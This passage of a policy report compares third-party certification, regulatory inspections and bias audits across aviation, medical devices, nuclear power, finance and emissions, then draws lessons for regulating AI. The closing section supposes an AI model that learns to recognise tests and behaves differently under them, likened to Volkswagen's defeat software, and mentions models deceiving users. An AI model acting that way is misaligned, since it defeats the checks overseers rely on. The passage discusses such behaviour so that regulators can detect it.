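According to Courthouse News, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*, reports that Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its importance. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the change.

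In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, the only person prosecutors charged.

### Where the investigations disagree

The House committee concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, on a rudder cable in the MAX and on lightning protection in another aircraft. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives who had felt pressure may have been more willing to reply, or more afraid to, so the true share is uncertain.

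The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, took a milder view of delegation. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that delegating a high share of the work does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. For the 737 MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel suspected that a staff shortage was partly responsible, and some FAA engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

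The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process was inadequate and did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough. Gates reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers or technical project managers, while the Boeing organisation that acted for the FAA had 1,500.

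If the FAA had kept every task related to MCAS, it might still have missed the danger. After the first crash, FAA staff concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment Boeing had submitted. But an engineer who has to approve an unclear document can at least send it back with questions, and delegation left fewer FAA engineers in that position. The panel's conclusion therefore seems right about delegation in general, and the committee's about the MAX.

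The regulator's own testing was also open to influence. The Senate Commerce Committee found that when the FAA tested the repaired aircraft, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### The 2020 reform and Boeing's position since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including about systems that act without a pilot's command. The act also restricts delegated certification of new, critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions behind them, and it protects delegated staff from interference.

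The act allows larger fines for pressuring these employees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had recently agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. That is a tiny fraction of the price of one airliner, so a company with a delivery deadline had little financial reason to fear the old penalties.

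The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the official summary still lists two as open. One is to update the rule for modified aircraft to deal properly with new technology, a gap that allowed MCAS to be certified.

An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations. One was that, well after the reform, Boeing pressured a delegated employee to approve a 737 MAX that the employee had found non-compliant.

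The FAA has nevertheless kept delegating, and renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. It had separately withdrawn Boeing's power to issue the final certificate that declares each new aircraft fit to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In late September 2025 it restored part of that power, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch the production line. It also lets the FAA compare its findings with Boeing's on similar aircraft, and the re-checks in Gujarat exposed misreporting through a similar comparison.

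### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

In the EU, a manufacturer can itself declare most of the lowest-risk medical devices compliant. For riskier devices, it hires a notified body, which examines the technical documents and the manufacturer's quality system (its procedures for making every unit to the approved design). If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate that lets the manufacturer put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. National authorities designate and supervise the notified bodies but do not normally approve individual devices.

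A manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state, so a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the flaws of a recalled model, and reported that a Slovak notified body was ready to approve it.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) obtained approval for breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone, then filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. The French regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010, after surgeons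 had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court left the question of when a notified body owes patients compensation to national law.

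Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had received no such evidence. French courts reached a different result on the same inspections under the same EU directive. France's highest court overturned a judgment that had favoured the company in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

For safety, it matters more that TÜV Rheinland could do nearly everything the directive explicitly demanded and still miss a fraud that lasted years. A certifier that looks for evidence only after a warning depends on someone else to give one. The EU's newer Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples from production.

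### Devices approved first in the EU or first in the US

The best-known comparison of the two systems is a study by Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, published in the BMJ in 2016. They followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
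| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

At the US-first group's rate, the EU-first group would have had about 33 devices with alerts or recalls instead of 62. After adjusting for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, the researchers found that a device approved first in the EU was 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall at any given time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the risk was very likely higher for EU-first devices, but how much higher is uncertain. The interval is wide partly because only 11 devices in the US-first group had problems.

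The whole difference cannot be attributed to private certification, because the legal standards also differed. In the period studied, EU law required a device to be safe and to perform as intended. For high-risk devices, the FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, usually from clinical trials. A government agency applying the weaker European standard might have approved the same devices as the notified bodies did.

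Manufacturers may also have taken their more experimental devices to Europe first, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. Of the 232 EU-first devices, 103 never received American approval during the study, whereas all 77 US-first devices also passed the European system. Recalls can also reflect closer monitoring rather than worse devices. The study is good evidence that the European system as a whole let more problems through, but weaker evidence about who should do the checking.

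Hwang and colleagues also looked for published results of the main clinical trial for each of 75 devices they considered major innovations. They found results for only 37, so doctors often could not check the evidence behind a certificate for themselves.

### Third-party review in the United States

The United States has tried a limited version of private review. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers of certain low- and moderate-risk medical devices have been able to pay an accredited organisation to review their application. The reviewer sends a recommendation to the FDA, which normally decides within 30 days. The programme excludes the highest-risk class, and only a small share of applications go through it.

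Little evidence has been published about the quality of these reviews. The most telling is the FDA's agreement with industry for the fee period that began in October 2017, in which the agency undertook to work towards ending its routine re-review of third parties' work through better training and auditing. FDA staff had evidently been repeating much of what the private reviewers did. Repeating the work protects against a careless reviewer, but it removes most of the savings that justify delegation. Recall rates would not show whether the private reviews are good, because the programme covers less risky devices and the FDA has checked the results.

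The FDA has had worse experiences with private laboratories, which manufacturers hire to produce test data for their applications. In 2024 it warned that some laboratories, many of them in China and India, had supplied fabricated data or copied results from other applications. It has since rejected data from particular laboratories. The laboratories are separate from the accredited reviewers, but even an honest reviewer can recommend a bad device by relying on their data.

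### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record. The House committee, though highly critical of the FAA, reports that American airlines had one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, with more than ten million flights a year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Regulators were delegating much of the certification work during this time, so delegation is at least compatible with a very high level of safety.

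The safety record does not show that delegation made flying safe. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation contributed too, and many aircraft in service were older designs that the FAA had certified before it introduced its current delegation programme between 2005 and 2009. The committee also thinks the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

The other serious argument for delegation is that it reduces delay. If the FAA did all the work itself, it would need far more engineers, or manufacturers would have to wait much longer while airlines kept flying older aircraft. In medicine, delay can harm people more directly. Of the 206 devices in Hwang and colleagues' study that both systems approved, 129 reached Europe first. Patients there got those devices earlier, including any that were faulty.

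Delegated certification can still be slow. When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, the notified bodies that certify them could not keep up with applications. In 2023 the EU had to extend the deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028.

### What makes delegation work

The failures suggest that the share of work a regulator delegates matters less than what it can still find out and do. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes to the MAX, which gave Boeing considerable influence over which parts the agency looked at. A regulator needs to judge for itself which changes are significant, and revisit that judgement when the design changes. It also needs enough experienced staff to take a delegated task back. The international panel recommended staffing the FAA's Boeing office so that the agency would never have to give up a task for lack of engineers.

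Delegated staff must be able to speak directly to the regulator without risking their careers. Some of Boeing's representatives were competent enough to notice the right problems years before the crashes. The notified body at PIP did not know about the problems there, so direct access to the regulator would not have helped. It needed unannounced visits, samples and purchase records, because a company that intends to deceive will prepare for a scheduled visit.

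Someone also has to oversee the certifiers and be able to remove them. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could revoke auditors' accreditation, with the government approving its standards. The threat of removal is credible only if enough good auditors would remain to do the work. Regulators can more easily stop relying on one testing laboratory among hundreds than on the staff of a manufacturer that builds much of the world's airliner fleet.

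These conditions come mainly from studying disasters, and some successful arrangements may lack them too. Nobody has run a trial of delegation comparable to the one in Gujarat. Even faultless delegation checks only what the rules cover. The international panel warned that as aircraft systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, complying with every rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. This problem is harder for AI because most of its technical standards are new or unfinished.

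### Who certifies AI under the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses the EU's existing notified-body scheme, but only for some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. For most uses on its high-risk list, developers assess their own systems.

| AI system | Who checks before sale | When the high-risk duties apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
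| High-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer or a notified body if the developer fully applies official European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Slow progress on the technical standards was a main reason for the postponement. General-purpose models need no certificate from a notified body, and the Commission supervises them directly.

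A developer that assesses its own hiring system has to check its quality system and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration and register the system in an EU database. It faces less outside control than Boeing did, because none of its employees formally act for a regulator and no authority has to approve the result before the system goes on sale. National authorities can investigate later and order the developer to correct or withdraw the system, but by then employers may have used it on thousands of applicants.

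Where a notified body does assess a biometric system, the Act gives it more access than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. It can examine the data the developer used for training and testing, demand further tests and run its own. It can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if it gives reasons and has exhausted every other reasonable way to verify compliance. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

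## Inspection and testing by regulators themselves

Government inspectors do not depend on the companies they inspect for repeat business, but they usually have far more sites than they can visit. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. Even with help from state agencies, it can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). The value of inspections therefore depends on what a visit changes and how well the regulator chooses sites.

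### Random safety inspections in California

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have recently had an accident, which makes it hard to tell whether their visits improve safety. These workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others, so simply comparing them with uninspected workplaces can make inspections look harmful. But injuries tend to fall after a sudden spike even without an inspection, which can make inspections look more effective than they are.

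From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency had not chosen, all belonging to single-site firms. The researchers matched each inspected firm with the one in the same industry and region that had the most similar number of employees.

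The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims, not the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so the number of logged injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer.

Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison group. Levine (2012) presented these results to a House subcommittee and said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

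The inspections did not seem to hurt business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on employment was a 2.7% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 5.8%. The estimate for sales was close to zero, but its interval ran from −8.4% to 8.8%, so the study could not rule out a considerable loss of sales at the average firm.

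Levine described the study as a randomised controlled trial, but the Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they built a comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on the list. The department's caution is justified, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

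A later study of federal inspections used a real lottery that OSHA ran among workplaces with high injury rates. It covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over that year and the next three. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

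The effect of an actual inspection was probably larger than 3%. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and also visited 24% of the others within the next three years, so the lottery raised the share of workplaces inspected by only about 56 percentage points. Dividing 3% by 0.56 gives a crude corrected estimate of about 5%. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated the effect of each inspection at 9% over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries. The 3% figure comes from an analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, so it is safer evidence that inspections have an effect, even if it understates the size of that effect.

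*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (confidence interval 3% to 43%). Few of those studies assigned inspections at random, so the results of the American inspection lottery are a better guide to the size of the effect.

### More inspections in Gujarat

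The researchers who tested private auditors in Gujarat also ran an experiment with the pollution regulator's own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) followed about 960 plants and randomly chose half for the regulator to inspect about twice as often, while inspections of the other half continued as usual. The researchers required random assignment, so the regulator's staff could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

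Plants with the extra inspections complied only slightly more. According to a 2014 working paper on the same experiment, the regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often but was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them. Most of the violations found in the extra inspections were less extreme than those the regulator punished harshly.

The treatment increased the number of inspections and also removed inspectors' discretion over the additional ones. To separate these effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of how much each plant pollutes and sends its inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.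 In simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and that the regulator can visit 20. If it picks plants at random, it will find two of the extreme polluters on average. If its suspicions are three times as good as chance, it will find six, and with perfect information it would find all ten. Duflo and colleagues concluded that Gujarat's regulator was in the middle case, with information that was poor but much better than none, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

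The threefold difference comes from a model, so it is less certain than the weak effect of the extra visits. Discretion also lets an official avoid inspecting a friend's factory, though in Gujarat its benefits seem to have outweighed any such favouritism. A regulator still needs some random inspections to learn how common violations are, since visits to the most suspicious plants will make violations look more common than they are.

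Statistics can also improve on inspectors' judgement. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by using machine learning to find the workplaces where a visit would help most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

Inspections of polluters have had clearer effects in the United States. Hanna and Oliva (2010) found in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* that plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. The response was stronger in industries where reducing pollution was cheap. Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, the inspections were not assigned at random.

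### Resident inspectors and Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. These resident inspectors walk through the plant, attend meetings, watch tests and repairs, and read the operator's reports of faults. The NRC can order a plant to shut down. METR's staff at Anthropic have similar access, but METR has no such authority.

Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed what GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of Congress, calls the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes in the reactor vessel's lid and corroded the steel, probably for several years. In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a pineapple-sized cavity that went all the way through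 the six-inch-thick steel to a thin lining, which had started to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

The inspectors knew about boric acid deposits on the lid and about air monitors clogged with the same substance. They did not understand that these could be signs of serious damage, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised the danger. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. (The inspectors had little experience to go on. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the case, only two similar instances of corrosion had occurred before, both in 1987.)

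The NRC was slow to use its authority even after it had reason to worry. In 2001, after cracked tubes were found at another plant, the agency asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for one it had planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but the agency agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February.

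GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even the NRC's estimate exceeded the level it normally accepts. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used guidance meant for a different kind of decision. Its inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they were concerned about FirstEnergy's finances. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that conclusion, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

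After the discovery, an NRC task force made 51 recommendations. The agency required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and gave inspectors more training on corrosion. The NRC reports that many plants then installed new lids made of more crack-resistant alloys. Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. The agency's later follow-up included reviews of 20 assessments of the plant by third-party organisations. GAO still thought the NRC had fixed the particular problem but not the general ones. It recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

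The case is a poor argument against resident inspectors, because an annual visitor would have been even less likely to see the deposits. The resident inspectors had the access they needed, but nobody had taught them what the deposits could indicate.

### Madoff and the checks that nobody made

Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, paid his investors with other investors' money while pretending to trade shares. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009) relates the conclusion of the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that the agency had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints to justify a thorough investigation. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's business but did not discover the fraud, which came out only when he confessed in December 2008.

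In 2006, Madoff gave SEC investigators the number of his account at a clearing house, which keeps records of who owns which shares. One request to the clearing house could have shown whether he held what he claimed. He later said he had expected the investigators to call it and catch him within days, but they did not follow up. Many of the staff had little experience with his kind of trading and spent much of their time on narrower questions, such as whether he had registered properly as an investment adviser.

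Corruption does not seem to explain the failure. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that inappropriate connections had influenced the SEC's work. The investigators also did not find that an SEC assistant director's relationship with Madoff's niece had affected the examinations. The SEC was independent enough and could demand the right documents, but its staff either did not know which ones to demand or did not bother to demand them.

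### Silicon Valley Bank and the unfinished warnings

Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, problems that supervisors had told it to correct. The previous summer, supervisors had begun preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement committing the bank to improvements, but they had not completed it.

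The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough about the problems they found. According to KQED, the Fed also blamed a 2019 relaxation of the rules for all but the biggest banks and a shift towards less assertive supervision. The Fed was assessing itself, but Michael Barr, who led the review, had become head of supervision only in July 2022, so he could criticise his predecessor's policies more easily than his own.

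A supervisor who finds a weakness has to decide how long to let the company fix it voluntarily. Waiting is often sensible, since a public order against a bank can frighten its depositors. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors waited, and the bank still had known weaknesses when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

### The offshore drilling regulator

Capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. The usual example is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history.

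The same agency leased the seabed to oil companies and collected their royalties, which brought the government billions of dollars a year. Strict inspections could slow the drilling that the leasing side of the agency depended on. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded in 2011 that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. Some of its staff had also become too friendly with the companies. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees at an office in Louisiana had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from industry, and that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

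There is better evidence of the gifts than of their effect on the disaster. Most were given several years earlier, and a different office oversaw the well that exploded. The commission found that the agency lacked the staff and technical expertise to oversee deepwater drilling, so honest inspectors might also have missed the danger. The conflict between revenue and safety is a more convincing cause than the gifts, because it affected the whole agency for decades. After the explosion, the government moved revenue collection, leasing and safety enforcement into separate bodies.

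Investigations like these follow disasters, so they provide little evidence of how often public inspection fails. If an inspector at another nuclear plant notices a leak early and the operator repairs it, few people outside the plant will hear about it.

### How outsiders and regulators caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's deception defeated the official test itself. It came to light in several steps:

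1. Volkswagen needed a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell each diesel model. In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds.
2. Volkswagen's software recognised this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It then turned on the full emissions controls. In normal driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, as EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains.
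3. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test two Volkswagens and a BMW. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens far exceeded the limit there but met it in the laboratory, whereas the BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road too.
4. The engineers published their results in 2014, and the EPA and California's air regulator began to investigate. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. California tested the updated cars and still found high emissions.
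5. The two agencies refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference. In September 2015 it admitted that the cars contained software designed to defeat the test, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

California used its authority again after the admission when it rejected Volkswagen's plan for repairing the cars in January 2016 (EPA, *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*). The EPA agreed with the decision.

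The engineers could show that something was wrong, but they had only three cars, could not see why the software behaved as it did and could not make Volkswagen explain. Regulators had that power but for years had no reason to use it, because neither the EPA's own laboratory tests of a few dozen cars a year nor the manufacturers' tests of cars already in use had revealed the problem. More laboratory tests of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the software would have detected them too.

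The outsiders also needed access to the cars, which was easy because anyone could buy or rent a Volkswagen. If the company had used the cars only on its private roads, the engineers would have needed its permission to test them.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

An AI inspector's findings will usually go out of date sooner than a workplace safety inspector's. A guard fitted to a saw can stay there for years, and the benefits of workplace safety inspections in California lasted at least five years. If an AI developer changes its main product every six weeks and an inspector comes twice a year, the inspector will see two of about nine versions released that year. In that case, inspecting the developer's release process or stationing inspectors permanently at the company makes more sense than testing the product occasionally.

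Inspectors also need to know what they are looking for. The NRC's inspectors failed to recognise a warning sign even though their industry had decades of operating experience. AI inspectors have much less experience to learn from and few accepted measurements. Engineers can measure a car's nitrogen oxide emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but there is no equivalent limit for how often a model may deceive its users. Without one, a regulator that finds a problem may argue with the developer for months about whether it is serious enough to act on, as the NRC did with FirstEnergy despite having far better data.

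The finding about discretion applies differently to AI. A regulator could inspect every frontier developer because there are so few, but each has far more records than anyone can read, so inspectors would have to choose which models, teams and weeks to examine. Gujarat's regulator had years of experience with the state's plants to guide its inspections. A new AI regulator would have to rely more on incident reports, complaints from employees and outside researchers' findings. The regulator would be wise to examine some records at random too, both to find out how common problems are and to check whether its suspicions are accurate.

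An AI regulator can check a developer's account of its computing power by asking the cloud companies that rent it the chips, just as the SEC could have checked Madoff's claims with the clearing house. This simple check works only for rented chips, and only if the regulator thinks to make it.

Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use is a good way to investigate both Volkswagen's software and an AI model that recognises tests. An AI regulator with the power to demand records of real use could make this comparison, which outside researchers usually cannot. But people at Volkswagen had designed the software and could explain it, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. If a regulator demands an explanation, the developer may not have one. The regulator would then have to decide whether to restrict the model without the kind of admission that settled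 the Volkswagen case.

Governments that want their AI companies to beat foreign rivals have a conflict like the one at the drilling regulator. Separating safety enforcement from industry promotion reduces that conflict inside an agency, but ministers who care about both can still pressure the enforcers.

It will also be harder to find out whether AI inspections work. Levine and colleagues could compare hundreds of firms and count injuries using insurance claims filed for other reasons. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, the worst harms would be rare, and there is no comparable independent record of smaller harms.

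## AI hiring tools, medical devices and face recognition

A few kinds of AI system have already gone through years of compulsory audits or state testing. In each case, others later checked the same systems or assessors and found things the first check had missed.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain hiring and promotion software independently audited for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars auditors who helped develop or use the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

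The audit itself is a short calculation. The auditor divides the number of people in each group whom the tool selected by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. The impact ratio is then

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 men apply and 100 advance, while 150 women apply and 60 advance. The rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

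American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under the law, an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on an audit's outcome, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

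### What the impact ratio leaves out

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio between the two shares is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

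Employers that use the same tool can also pool their data. Suppose one employer advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while a smaller one advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The ratio of women's to men's advancement rates is 0.40 at the smaller employer but about 0.95 in the pooled data, and both employers may publish the pooled figure.

The calculation leaves out applicants who do not state their sex or race. In the first example, suppose that another 75 people applied without stating their sex, and that all of them were women. If none advanced, including them would lower the women's ratio from 0.80 to 0.53. If all advanced, women would have the higher rate.

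Small groups cause the opposite problem, because one person can change the result. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it also means the audits provide the least information about the smallest minorities.

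A Local Law 144 audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not have tested for the age discrimination alleged in Mobley v. Workday, the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software. A federal court allowed the case against the software company Workday to proceed in 2024 and conditionally certified it as a collective action in May 2025, according to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*.

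The audit also does not test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants at random would select from each group at about the same rate and so get excellent ratios.

### Few published audits, and gaps in those

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the published audits in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

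The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence such as a manager's opinion. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs the output. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean a violation, an exemption or a web page that nobody could find. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

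Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. The tools might be that fair, but employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence for a discrimination case. Such a case can cost an employer more than the city's maximum penalty for not publishing, which was about $547,500 a year. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. New York State may have strengthened the motive to withhold results in December 2025, when it wrote into law that people can sue over a practice's discriminatory effect even if nobody intended it.

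For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every published audit they could find, 116 in all. (Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data.) In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Many audits can contain a low ratio even when low ratios are rare, because one audit can report many ratios. The city's worked example for a selection tool contains 23, and if each had an independent 2% chance of falling below 0.8, about 37% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

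The audits varied widely in quality, and 83% of them lacked demographic data for some applicants. Where auditors disclosed how many applicants lacked data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to the group in question. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that those applicants resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%.

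In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants, but some auditors used scores from a random number generator as test data, so their audits contain no information about the hiring tool.

### The Comptroller checks the city's work

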